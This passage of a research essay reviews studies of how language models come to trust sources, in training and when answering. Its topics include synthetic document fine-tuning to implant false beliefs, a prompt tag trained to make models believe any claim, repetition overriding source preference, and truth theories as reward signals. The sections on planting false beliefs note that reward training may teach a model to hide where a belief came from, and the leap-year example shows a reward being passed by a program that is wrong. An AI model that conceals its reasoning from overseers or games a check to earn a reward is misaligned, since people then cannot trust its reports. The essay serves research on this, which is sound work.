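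Language models make mistakes when they rewrite text, some more than others. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini revise news articles, then had language models answer questions using the revised articles as reference material. Accuracy hardly changed with ChatGPT's versions but clearly dropped with Gemini's. The study tested looking up facts rather than training, but a model trained on the revised articles would have been exposed to the same distortions.

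Grokipedia's errors can also reach people who never visit the site. In January 2026, the Guardian found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to a little over a dozen test questions. According to Geo News' *New ChatGPT model, GPT-5.2, caught fetching content from Musk's Grokipedia*, the citations appeared mostly in answers to obscure questions, and not in answers about the attack on the US Capitol or misinformation about HIV. OpenAI replied that its models draw on many sources and apply safety filters. Anthropic's Claude has also cited Grokipedia.

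A citation usually means that a chatbot found a page while searching the web, so it doesn't show that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 on Grokipedia. But people publish chatbots' answers online, where the next crawl can collect them. Obscure subjects are the most exposed, because few other documents exist to contradict an error. Grokipedia also copied so much from Wikipedia that a statement in both may seem to have two independent sources when it has only one.

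## Do models learn during training which sources to believe?

The experiments with web addresses don't settle whether a model comes to believe one source more than another. Training could have this effect if one source's statements usually agree with the rest of the text and another's usually don't. Two experiments with invented sources suggest that it does. A later study seems to contradict this, because its models learned false claims about equally well whether or not the documents looked credible.

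### Random tags with a track record

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) invented two sources that differed only in their track records. Each source was a random six-character string, called a tag, so the model couldn't have learned anything about it in pretraining.

The researchers gave each of 4,000 famous people a random alias, such as "xyz", and wrote two kinds of text about them. The first kind, a definition, consists of a tag that stands for a source, an alias and a name. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that the source "qwerty" claims xyz is Cleopatra. The second kind is a question and answer that uses the alias instead of the name, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". Each person had six questions, which covered sex, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality.

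The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages and then tested it:

1. In the first stage, the model trained on definitions together with questions and answers. For 1,000 people, the definition had the reliable tag and the answers fitted the person it named. For another 1,000, it had the unreliable tag and the answers didn't fit. The definition might name Socrates, for example, while the answers placed the person in the United Kingdom.
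2. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new people, 320 for each tag, without any questions or answers.
3. In the test, the researchers asked about the new aliases and counted the answers that matched the person in the definition.

Nothing in the second stage shows whether a definition is right, so the tag is the only clue. The model's answers matched definitions with the reliable tag more often. The researchers say it internalised those definitions more, meaning it treated them as true when answering related questions. The gap was small but consistent over 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. The gap was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model got fewer of those questions right.

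The model's prediction loss on the definitions was practically the same for both tags, so it had memorised both sets about equally well. It differed in how much it used each set to answer questions.

The gap became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Part of this growth may come from larger models knowing more, since a model can't detect the conflict in the Socrates example unless it knows where Socrates lived. The researchers found the same effect in Llama 2 and the larger GPT-Neo models. They also list T5, an older type of model, as a replication, but in their appendix they describe the T5 results as unclear.

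In another experiment, the researchers varied how well the tags predicted which definitions were right. When the tags predicted nothing, the model treated definitions with either tag alike, and the difference in treatment grew as the tags became more informative. When the tags were 95% predictive, the model internalised the reliable tag's few wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's few right ones. It did so even though the first stage of training had included answers that contradicted those wrong definitions, so the model's trust in the source outweighed direct evidence.

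More direct evidence can make the source irrelevant. In a simpler task, the researchers trained a small model from scratch to determine whether an alias's secret number appeared in a list. The tags had a weak effect when the training text contained 12 questions about each alias. With more questions, the model became much more accurate, and even correct definitions no longer affected its accuracy.

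The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When the researchers asked directly for names, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. If it had simply learned to trust one tag and distrust the other, it should have treated the new tag as something in between. The researchers are unsure why it didn't. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better on the reliable tag's definitions than on the new tag's. The two-stage experiment is therefore better evidence that a model learns to discount an unreliable source than that it learns to give a reliable one extra weight.

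### How a tag could change what the model learns

Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, called its gradient. If the definition "xyz is Cleopatra" pushes them in roughly the same direction as the question and answer "What did xyz do? Queen", training on the definition alone also makes "Queen" a more likely answer. If the two directions are unrelated, the model can memorise the definition without getting better at the question.

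Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage aligns the gradients from definitions with those from the matching questions when the definitions have the reliable tag, but not when they have the unreliable one. They measured alignment with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After the first stage, the gradients from definitions of new people were more closely aligned with those from the matching questions if the definitions had the reliable tag, even though the model had not yet trained on those definitions.

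This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. A different measure, the squared distance between gradients, showed no effect or possibly the opposite one, probably because the gradients for the reliable tag were also longer. The researchers also tried larger batches, which average more examples before each parameter update. In theory, this makes training less likely to align gradients. The gap between the tags shrank, and it nearly disappeared when a batch contained almost the whole dataset. But accuracy fell on every kind of question, so the smaller gap may have had another cause.

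Another possibility is that the model stores each definition along with its tag and checks the tag when it answers. The researchers tested this by using a linear probe to predict, from the model's activations during a question, which tag had accompanied the alias's definition. With the standard word order, the probe failed. This is only weak evidence that the information is missing, but it suggests that the tag affects how the model stores a claim, not how it judges the claim later. If so, a model might keep a belief without a record of its source, and learning later that the source was unreliable wouldn't help it revise that belief.

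### Two news sources that disagree

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested something similar with the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unsourced descriptions that each matched one of the two outlets. They then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do.

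They set TechNews's reliability by choosing how many of the unattributed descriptions matched it, with the rest matching BusinessNews. When TechNews was right for 50% of the chatbots, the model gave TechNews's version for 60% of the new chatbots. It did so for 92% at 75% reliability, 100% at 90% reliability, and 98% at 100% reliability.

When TechNews was right 75% of the time, a model that matched frequencies would have followed it 75% of the time. The trained model came close to following it on every question, which is more accurate. When the two sources were equally reliable, the model followed TechNews 60% of the time. This may be noise, or the name may have made TechNews seem a more natural source for facts about chatbots.

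The experiment tested only whether the model could repeat a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried to make a model behave the way the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive. The model also learned about all 60 chatbots in a single stage, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sources' track records changed what the model stored or only which version it retrieved. The two-stage design with tags is better evidence that a source's track record changes what a model stores.

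### Forty thousand documents that agree

In both of these experiments, the sources are a single word or string and each claim is one line long. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, worked with text that looks more like the web. They wanted to know how deeply a model can come to believe a false claim, and they used a method called synthetic document fine-tuning:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background and consequences.
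2. Have a language model plan and write many kinds of document set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, then criticise and revise them.
3. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, so the model doesn't start mentioning the claim everywhere.
4. Fine-tune a chat model on the mixture.

One set of documents presents 450°F as the standard temperature for baking cakes, when it is 350°F. The researchers implanted 24 false claims in this way, mostly one at a time, in a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Some described plausible recent events, and others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

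A model might repeat a claim without believing it, so the researchers used three kinds of test. First, they tested whether the model used the claim in tasks that only indirectly involved it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Second, they tested whether the belief survived scrutiny. They told the model that it had been fine-tuned on something false, asked it to criticise a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Third, they applied truth probes to the model's activations.

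The plausible claims passed most of these tests. Models sometimes defended the claims by citing details from the invented documents, and up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning didn't reliably change their answers. The least plausible claims did worse. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

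Except for the most implausible claims, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. The "truth direction" that a probe finds can therefore reflect what the model absorbed from its training text, including text written to deceive it.

Slocum and colleagues then studied what makes the documents effective. In one experiment, they tested credibility by making four versions of the finished documents with minimal edits. The first attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, the second attributed them to believable fictional ones, and the third removed all affiliations and signs of credibility. These three versions worked equally well. The fourth replaced technical language with everyday wording, which weakened belief on some tests. But it also made the documents more generic, so the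 loss of technical tone may not have been the cause.

Consistency and directness mattered much more. In a separate experiment, the researchers started with documents that sometimes contradicted the invented world, supported the claim only vaguely, and contained obvious signs of being fake, such as unfilled "[Name Here]" placeholders. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly each greatly strengthened the model's belief, while making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

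The variety of the documents mattered too. With the total fixed at 40,000, generating them from more distinct prompts barely changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in indirect tasks. Berglund and colleagues had found something similar. After training on 300 identical copies of each chatbot's description, GPT-3 acted on the descriptions at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% without training. With 300 paraphrases instead, it did so 17% of the time.

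These results concern the documents a model learns from, not source labels in a prompt. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) assumes that such labels affect which claims a model trusts.

### One tag for any claim

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every claim. In a follow-up, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on documents about many false claims. Each document followed a prompt that stated its claim inside the tag. They also included some true claims so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

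They then put new false claims in the tag and asked the model about them. They counted an answer as belief only if it relied on the claim and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning mentioned the prompt as a source. On simple questions, the rate of belief was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The number of documents about each claim mattered less. In a run with 40 claims, going from 100 to 500 documents per claim raised the rate only from 28% to 32%.

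The tag resembles a source with a perfect record, because in training its content always matched the document that followed. The result fits the idea that a model learns to rely on a source when doing so helps it predict other text. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tag's record, because it had no second tag whose claims were often wrong. The claim is also in the model's prompt when it answers, so the model may be following an instruction.

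Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of this inside the model, using a method that translates intermediate activations into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" came up about as rarely as they did for true claims. But when challenged, the model gave up these beliefs more often than beliefs from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning. The researchers used reward training to further reduce mentions of the prompt, but they warn that this may have taught the model to hide its source without believing the claim any more strongly.

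### Record or prestige?

One hypothesis that reconciles these results is that a model learns to rely on a source when the source's statements help it predict other training text. A prestigious name alone wouldn't help with that. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) similarly explains the experiments with tags and news outlets by proposing that the model infers a source's reliability from whether other training text supports the source's statements.

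The benefit depends on how often the source agrees with the other documents. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and a source gives the same answer as the other documents 90% of the time. A model that ignores the source has an average loss of 0.69 on the answer in those documents, while a model that relies on it to the right degree has a loss of 0.33. If the source agrees with the other documents 75% of the time, the loss falls only to 0.56, and at 50% it doesn't fall at all. In the first stage of the experiment with tags, one tag's definitions helped predict the answers and the other's didn't. In the 40,000 documents, nearly every source supported the same claim, so a famous institution was no more useful for predicting the rest of the text than an unnamed author. The hypothesis would also explain why contradictions between the documents did so much damage, since they made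 each document less useful for predicting the others.

Another result from Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests the same thing. They used the words "is" and "is not" as tags and skipped the first stage, so the tags had a meaning but no track record in the fine-tuning data. The model did better on the "is" definitions when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as where a person lived. Random tags with a track record had made a difference on both kinds of question. The two results aren't fully comparable, though, because skipping the first stage also meant that the model had no practice with such questions.

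A record of this kind measures how well a source agrees with other text rather than with the facts, so a model might become more likely to believe a site on other subjects because the site states a widely repeated conspiracy theory. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of this danger but also hope that developers could use the same effect to teach models which sources are reliable.

One weakness of the hypothesis is that well-known institutions should already have a good track record from pretraining, because their statements often agree with other documents. If models learn from track records, they should have placed some of that trust in the synthetic documents that named these institutions. Perhaps they didn't because unreliable pages also cite famous universities, so a name inside a document is a poor guide to whether the document is right.

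Prestige might also have had a small effect that Slocum and colleagues missed, since they report only that they found no strong effects from changing the people and institutions. The gap between the random tags was small too, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues averaged it over hundreds of definitions and 20 runs. With 40,000 documents behind each claim in the Slocum study, an extra reason to believe it may hardly have mattered. But the change to everyday wording did weaken belief, so the tests could still detect some differences.

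To test the hypothesis, researchers could vary track record and prestige separately. They could train three models on realistic documents attributed to famous institutions and to invented ones. For the first model, the famous institutions' claims would agree with other documents 90% of the time and the invented ones' claims 50%. The second model would get the reverse, and for the third, both rates would be 70%. All three would then train on new claims, each from one group only, with no other documents to confirm or contradict them. The researchers would vary the number of documents per claim from ten to 10,000 and measure belief with the tests Slocum and colleagues used.

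If the hypothesis is right, the second model should believe the invented institutions more than the famous ones, and the third should believe both about equally. If all three models believe the famous institutions more when there are few documents, then prestige carries over from pretraining, and 40,000 documents probably outweighed it. If the record makes no difference with realistic documents, the effect of the random tags may not extend beyond very simple data, the only kind on which Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested it.

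## How do models weigh conflicting sources when they answer?

The major commercial chatbots can all search the web and answer from the pages they find. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, a program runs a search and puts text from several pages into the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer. Because the model's parameters don't change, any weighting of the pages happens while the model processes them and writes.

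Models can weigh sources very badly. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, recommended adding glue to pizza, apparently because of a joke on Reddit. ChatGPT's citations of Grokipedia raise a similar concern. Someone who knew how reliable each page was could apply the log-odds rule, but a model has only the text, the names of the sources and what it learned about those sources in training.

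### Which sources models favour

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) made 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables by changing one detail at a time in descriptions of 373 invented people, buildings, companies and other things. They showed a model both tables in a pair, asked it for the disputed detail, and measured how its answer changed when they named a source for each table. If a model gives table A's answer a probability of 50% without sources, and 60% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a private person, its preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. The sources were also invented, so the models couldn't know their reputations.

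The researchers tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Eleven favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private people and social media users. Overall, government ranked first and newspapers second. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. These preferences may be a reasonable default, but the experiment can't show whether they make answers more accurate, because its details were invented and have no true values.

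Khan, Amani and colleagues tested 12 models with real sources (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026). They gave a model two articles with the same content, labelled with different outlets or journals, and asked which was better. The preferences depended on the subject, which is sensible because a source's reliability varies by subject. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision.

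Other preferences made less sense. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the label gave its name, but only 53% when it gave its X handle. Some models favoured sources with more followers, and others those with fewer. Two models built on the same pretrained model had markedly different preferences, so training after pretraining must affect them.

A source label can also outweigh an article's content. Khan and colleagues gave models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked them to choose one. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the labels, the choices largely followed them, so models often chose a right-leaning outlet's article if it carried another outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source did little,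 and sometimes strengthened the preference. These results don't show whether the preferred outlets were more accurate, because the models chose articles and didn't judge particular claims.

Asking a model which sources it trusts doesn't reliably show which ones it favors when sources conflict. Schuster and colleagues compared the preferences models stated when asked directly about credibility with those they showed when resolving conflicts. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference went the same way as the one shown and was significantly stronger. In 38, it went significantly the opposite way.

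### Repetition against reliability

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether repeating a claim could overcome a model's preference for government sources. They gave models one table from a government agency and a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways. The table below shows how much each presentation changed the models' preference, compared with a single table from one social media user.

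| How the social media claim appeared | Average change |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| One table, attributed to two users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |

A model can be right to follow two users over one agency. Suppose the agency is right 80% of the time and the users are independent and each right 70% of the time. By the log-odds rule, the agency has a weight of 1.39 and the users have a combined weight of 1.69. If one user says the same thing twice, the weight is still only 0.85, so the model should follow the agency.

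The models responded mainly to the amount of text. A copy that added no evidence moved them 30 points, enough to make them all favour the social media claim. Naming a second user above the same table moved them only six points, and they still favoured the agency. Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect, in which people judge a statement more accurate after hearing it again. This sensitivity to repetition is a serious weakness in a system that reads the web, where many sites may carry the same article.

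The researchers tried telling models to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated. The original model processed each pair of tables without repetition, and the trained copy learned to match its probabilities in two situations:

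loss = 0.2 × (difference without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference with repetition)

Here "difference" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6 when a government source conflicted with an unattributed claim. When nothing was repeated, the model's preference for the government source fell only from 29.6 points to 21.5. The training examples used only newspapers and private people as sources, so the training's effect carried over to kinds of source it had not included.

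The method makes a model consistent, which helps accuracy only if its original preferences were good. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have worked in their experiment. Duplicates are harder to remove on the web, where sites often repeat a claim in different words, but the researchers didn't test whether their training would help there.

### When only a bad source has the answer

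A search may find only one page that answers a question, and that page may be unreliable. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examines how models handle this, using documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. A language model wrote the documents in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and each came with a matching web address. The prompts included a warning to disregard untrustworthy sources.

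The table shows how often four models failed when the unreliable source was fan fiction. In the first task, a model failed if it answered the question instead of saying it didn't know. In the second, it failed if it didn't give Britannica's answer. In the third, it failed if its summary included a fact found only in the fan fiction.

| Model | Only the story has the answer | Britannica contradicts the story | Summary using both |
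|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose Britannica's answer over the story's, so it could evidently distinguish the better source. But when only the story had an answer, o3 nearly always repeated it. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better than others, but they also sometimes failed to apply their own judgements. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning stated that fan fiction was not a factual source, but its summary included a grant programme that only the story mentioned.

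Repeating the story's answer is somewhat defensible, because the agencies were invented and no better source existed. Some models also suspected that the information was fictional. But their instructions were to say "I don't know" if they lacked reliable information, and a budget figure in a short story is not reliable information about a real agency.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also used real news articles. They paired Reuters reports with reports on the same events from unreliable sites and added a small invented detail to each. GPT-4o failed to give Reuters' version 28.8% of the time, compared with an average of 20.3% on the invented documents. The real articles were closer to each other in style, which may have made the better source harder to recognise. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the failure rates may be much lower in current ones.

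A model can go wrong by misjudging how reliable a source is, or by judging it correctly and then not using that judgement. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, designed a benchmark called Learn2Discern that can separate these failures. It uses questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. Each trial works as follows:

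1. The model answers the question from memory.
2. The researchers tell it that a certain news site gave another answer, which is the true figure multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers measure how far its answer moved.

The researchers used 132 real sites with independent scores for reliability and popularity. Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, models revised their answers almost as much for unreliable sites as for reliable ones. Popularity affected their answers about twice as much as reliability did, though neither had much effect. Popularity is a poor substitute for reliability, since the sites included popular gossip sites with low scores for factual accuracy.

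The models also shifted their answers about as far towards claims that were less accurate than their own answers as towards more accurate ones. Suppose the true figure is 40%, a model first answers 30%, and a site gives 80%. The model's answer is off by 10 points and the site's by 40, so the model should hardly change its answer. Newer and larger models were better at resisting such claims, probably because they had learned more about the subjects, but they were no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

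Researchers can separate the two failures by having a model rate each site before it revises its answer. They can then compare the ratings with the independent scores to see whether the model misjudges the site, and with its revisions to see whether it uses its own judgement. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models used sources better when asked for a rating first, which suggests that part of the problem was failing to use a judgement they could already make. Misjudgement probably contributes too, since earlier studies found that models reproduce human reliability ratings only moderately well.

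Models had clear preferences in the experiments by Schuster and colleagues but hardly distinguished between sites in Learn2Discern. One likely reason is that the earlier experiments put two equally plausible claims side by side, so even a weak preference for one source could decide the answer, while Learn2Discern presents one claim at a time. Its sources are also all news sites, which differ less obviously than a government agency and an anonymous user. A site's reliability in reporting news may also be a poor guide to whether it would quote a survey from 1973 correctly, so ignoring its score on such questions is not always a mistake.

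### A hint that should change nothing

When researchers state exactly how reliable a source is, Bayes' rule gives how much a model should change its belief. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested models against this standard on four-option MMLU questions. They told a model that a predictor was right a certain percentage of the time and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. Then they told the model which option the predictor had picked.

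Suppose a model gives D, one of four options, a probability of 49%, and a predictor that is right 25% of the time picks D. If D is right, the predictor has a 25% chance of picking it. If another option is right, the predictor is wrong 75% of the time and picks D in a third of those cases, which is also 25%. Because the predictor is equally likely to pick D either way, the model should still give D a probability of 49%.

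In general, a predictor with accuracy *r* should change the log-odds of the option it picks by the same weight that Knowledge-Based Trust gives a source, here with three possible wrong answers:

change = ln(3*r*/(1 − *r*))

This is zero when *r* is 25%, negative below that and positive above it.

The researchers tested this on two small reasoning models, Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. They used 200 questions for each model and sampled at least 200 answers to every question, with and without the hint. Without the hint, each model chose the suggested option 49% of the time on average. After a hint from the predictor with 25% accuracy, Gemma chose it 72% of the time and Qwen 85%. The average change in log-odds was 1.59 for Gemma and 2.70 for Qwen. By Bayes' rule, changes of that size would be right for predictors that were about 62% and 83% accurate.

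| Stated accuracy | Change by Bayes' rule | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

If a predictor is never right, the option it picks must be wrong, yet both Gemma and Qwen became more likely to choose that option. Gemma hardly responded to the stated accuracy, so it followed bad advice too much and excellent advice too little. Qwen followed a predictor with 95% accuracy about as much as it should have, but it followed all the less accurate ones far too readily.

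The models could move away from an option when told to. When the hint was that a professor thought the answer was *not* a certain option, the log-odds of that option fell by 1.5 for Gemma and 3.1 for Qwen. But they failed to infer from a predictor's low accuracy that its choice was probably wrong.

Describing the source in words worked better than giving a percentage. A suggestion from a professor raised the log-odds by 3.42 for Gemma and 3.86 for Qwen, compared with 2.08 and 2.40 for a suggestion from the user's dog. Even a suggestion from a malicious actor trying to mislead the model raised them by about 0.44. When the researchers put hints inside a passage that looked like a web search result, a warning not to rely on the passage reduced its influence but didn't remove it.

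One explanation is that a model treats a hint as a sign of what the user wants, whatever it says about the source. In some samples with the malicious actor, the model's reasoning treated the suggestion as an instruction. Guo and colleagues also showed how training could produce this behaviour. They rewarded a very small model for following hints from two sources, one informative and one uninformative, and it learned to follow the uninformative one too. They don't claim this happened to Gemma and Qwen, whose training they couldn't examine.

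The comparison uses how often a model gives each answer without a hint as a measure of its belief in that answer, which is only an approximation. A bigger limitation is that all the models in the study had only about 2 to 4 billion parameters, because sampling hundreds of answers to each question takes a lot of compute. A much larger model could presumably do the calculation if asked, but the experiment can't show whether it would use the stated accuracy when answering an ordinary question.

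### What a good record counts for

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* tested how far six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, extend a source's good record in one subject to claims about other subjects. The models saw 20 weeks of river forecasts by two people in an invented village. One forecaster was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10. All six models gave a new river forecast more credence if it came from the better forecaster, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale.

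The two forecasters then endorsed explanations of other events in the village. For example, a recurring fever might come from conditions in the goat pens or from the spirits of the burial ground. Five models gave natural explanations 18 to 30 points more credence when the better forecaster endorsed them, but the difference for spiritual explanations was at most six points. The sixth model, Llama 3.3, made little use of the forecasters' record except when judging river forecasts.

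The record may have had little effect on the spiritual explanations because the models began with almost no belief in them. The study tested this by asking the models to answer as lifelong residents of a village where spirits are taken to exist. Initial belief in the spiritual explanations then ranged from 26 to 63 points. For GPT-5 and two Claude models, the better forecaster still raised belief in natural explanations by about 25 points and in spiritual ones by only five to nine. For Qwen, the gap disappeared. The study collected only one response to each prompt in this version, so the differences between models are uncertain.

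The models' trust in the better forecaster also depended on how he said he made his forecasts. Every model gave his record less weight on natural explanations, by about 5 to 18 points, when he said a river spirit told him the forecasts than when he said he read a measuring post, even though his record was the same. This could be reasonable, because someone who reads a measuring post has shown some skill at observing nature. But skill at forecasting a river is also little evidence of knowledge about goat pens, so the models may have trusted him too much on natural causes. We can't tell from the study, because it doesn't specify what caused the fever.

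In another experiment in the same study, models rated the credibility of grand but meaningless statements from a scientist or a spiritual leader. When the statements used New Age language, people had rated the scientist higher, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale, while the models usually rated the spiritual leader higher. When the statements used the vocabulary of physics instead, most models rated the scientist higher. The models seem to have rated meaningless statements as more credible when the style matched the speaker. The experiment used only two statements of each kind, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

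## What can count as true when a system is trained?

The study of the invented village never specified what caused the fever, so nobody could mark the models' explanations right or wrong. A developer who wants to reward true answers has to settle such questions, because training requires a procedure that gives every answer a score.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a statement true. A person can hold one theory of what truth is while using a test that suits another. For example, someone who thinks truth is a match with the facts may still ask a panel of doctors whether a medical answer is correct. But four well-known theories each suggest a different way to score answers, and each way fails in different cases.

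### What each theory would reward

On the correspondence theory, a statement is true if it matches the facts. The closest training signal is a direct check, such as taking a measurement, running a program or having software verify each step of a proof. These checks don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, but they cover only what somebody thought to check. Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that recognises leap years, and rewards it if the program is right about 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024. A program that counts every year divisible by four earns the full reward, but it wrongly counts 2100. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement means the same as the original claim.

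According to the coherence theory, a statement is true if it belongs to a consistent system of statements. A developer can apply this without an answer key by penalising a model for contradicting itself, as Burns and colleagues did with their probe. But a model that dated every historical event ten years too late would still get the order of events and the intervals between them right. Its errors would be consistent, as with Krestnikov's single false rule, so the penalty would not correct them.

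A contradiction also doesn't show which statement is wrong. Suppose a model outputs that the Nile is longer than the Amazon, that the Amazon is longer than the Yangtze, and that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. Reversing any one of these statements would remove the contradiction.

Consensus theories equate truth with what informed people agree on, or would agree on after enough inquiry. The matching training signal is a label from experts or crowd workers, which developers can collect for almost any question. The method fails when most labellers share a mistake, and taking a majority vote among more of them makes the error more likely. If 60% of the available labellers believe a misconception, one picked at random will reward it 60% of the time, but a majority vote of 101 will reward it about 98% of the time. Agreement after enough inquiry is a more plausible account of truth, but developers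 can't wait for that inquiry to finish before they train a system.

Pragmatists connect truth with success in practice. A developer can apply this by asking a model for forecasts and scoring them once the outcomes are known. A common penalty is (*p* − outcome)², where *p* is the probability the model gave to the event and the outcome is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A model gets the lowest penalty on average by reporting its actual estimate of the probability. But a false theory can predict well. Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, predicted the positions of the planets about as well as Copernicus's Sun-centred theory of 1543, so scoring their predictions at the time would have given little reason to prefer either. Some forecasts also cause the outcomes they predict. If enough depositors read that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the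 failure.

Combining signals catches more errors than using any one alone. The model with the shifted history would pass every consistency test until someone asked it to date a solar eclipse described in a chronicle. That question would expose the error because astronomers can calculate when past eclipses happened. But combining signals helps only if at least one of them is relevant to the claim being checked.

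### Statements that resist a label

People who try to collect only clear facts still end up with some doubtful ones. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues told two language models to write true and false statements and to leave out opinions and politics. The researchers inspected several hundred of the statements and judged only 90% to 95% to be objectively true or false.

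Some doubtful statements can be checked once the missing context is added. "Croatia's currency is the kuna" was true in 2022 and false in 2023, so two web pages can contradict each other even though both were correct when written. "Water boils at 100°C" is true at sea level but false on top of Mount Everest, where water boils at about 70°C. "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories but false as a claim about real residents of London. A developer can add the date, altitude or story to the sentence before labeling it. Otherwise, training may penalize a model for a correct answer.

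A vague statement can remain unsettled even when all the relevant facts are known. Suppose ten people know that a man is 180 cm tall, and six of them call him tall. A model trained on their answers will learn to give "he is tall" a probability of about 0.6. It might give the same probability to a claim about his birthplace because it retained little information about where he was born. Evidence could settle his birthplace, but no further measurement will settle whether he is tall, and the probability alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

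Experts disagree about some questions that have an answer, such as how much a minimum wage reduces employment. A developer might use the share of economists who accept a claim as the probability that it is true. But economists have read many of the same studies, so their opinions aren't independent, just as websites that copy one another aren't. If 70% of economists accept a claim, it could be much more or much less than 70% likely to be true. A safer label would be "70% of economists in this survey accept the claim", which anyone can check against the survey. However, the model would then learn what economists think, when the user wants to know whether the claim is true.

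Evaluative statements, such as "the death penalty is wrong", are even harder. Philosophers disagree about whether they can be true or false. Researchers can look for evidence on some related factual questions, such as whether the death penalty deters murder, but two people could agree on every such fact and still disagree about whether the death penalty is wrong. When someone labels that statement true or false, the label reflects their own values.

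Evans and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't need a label for every statement. It would prohibit only "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. A system could call the man tall, or take either side on the minimum wage, but it couldn't claim that nobody has landed on the Moon. Someone would still have to decide what likelihood of falsehood is unacceptable.

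### Reward models trained on facts

Keeping political opinions out of the training data may not keep them out of the reward. Fulay and colleagues tested this with reward models, which are the models that score answers in reward training. The experiment worked as follows:

1. They took three sizes of Pythia, an open model family, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.
2. They trained each one to score true statements above false ones, using one of four collections: TruthfulQA, facts about people and things from Wikipedia, school-style science questions, and the statements that the language models had written.
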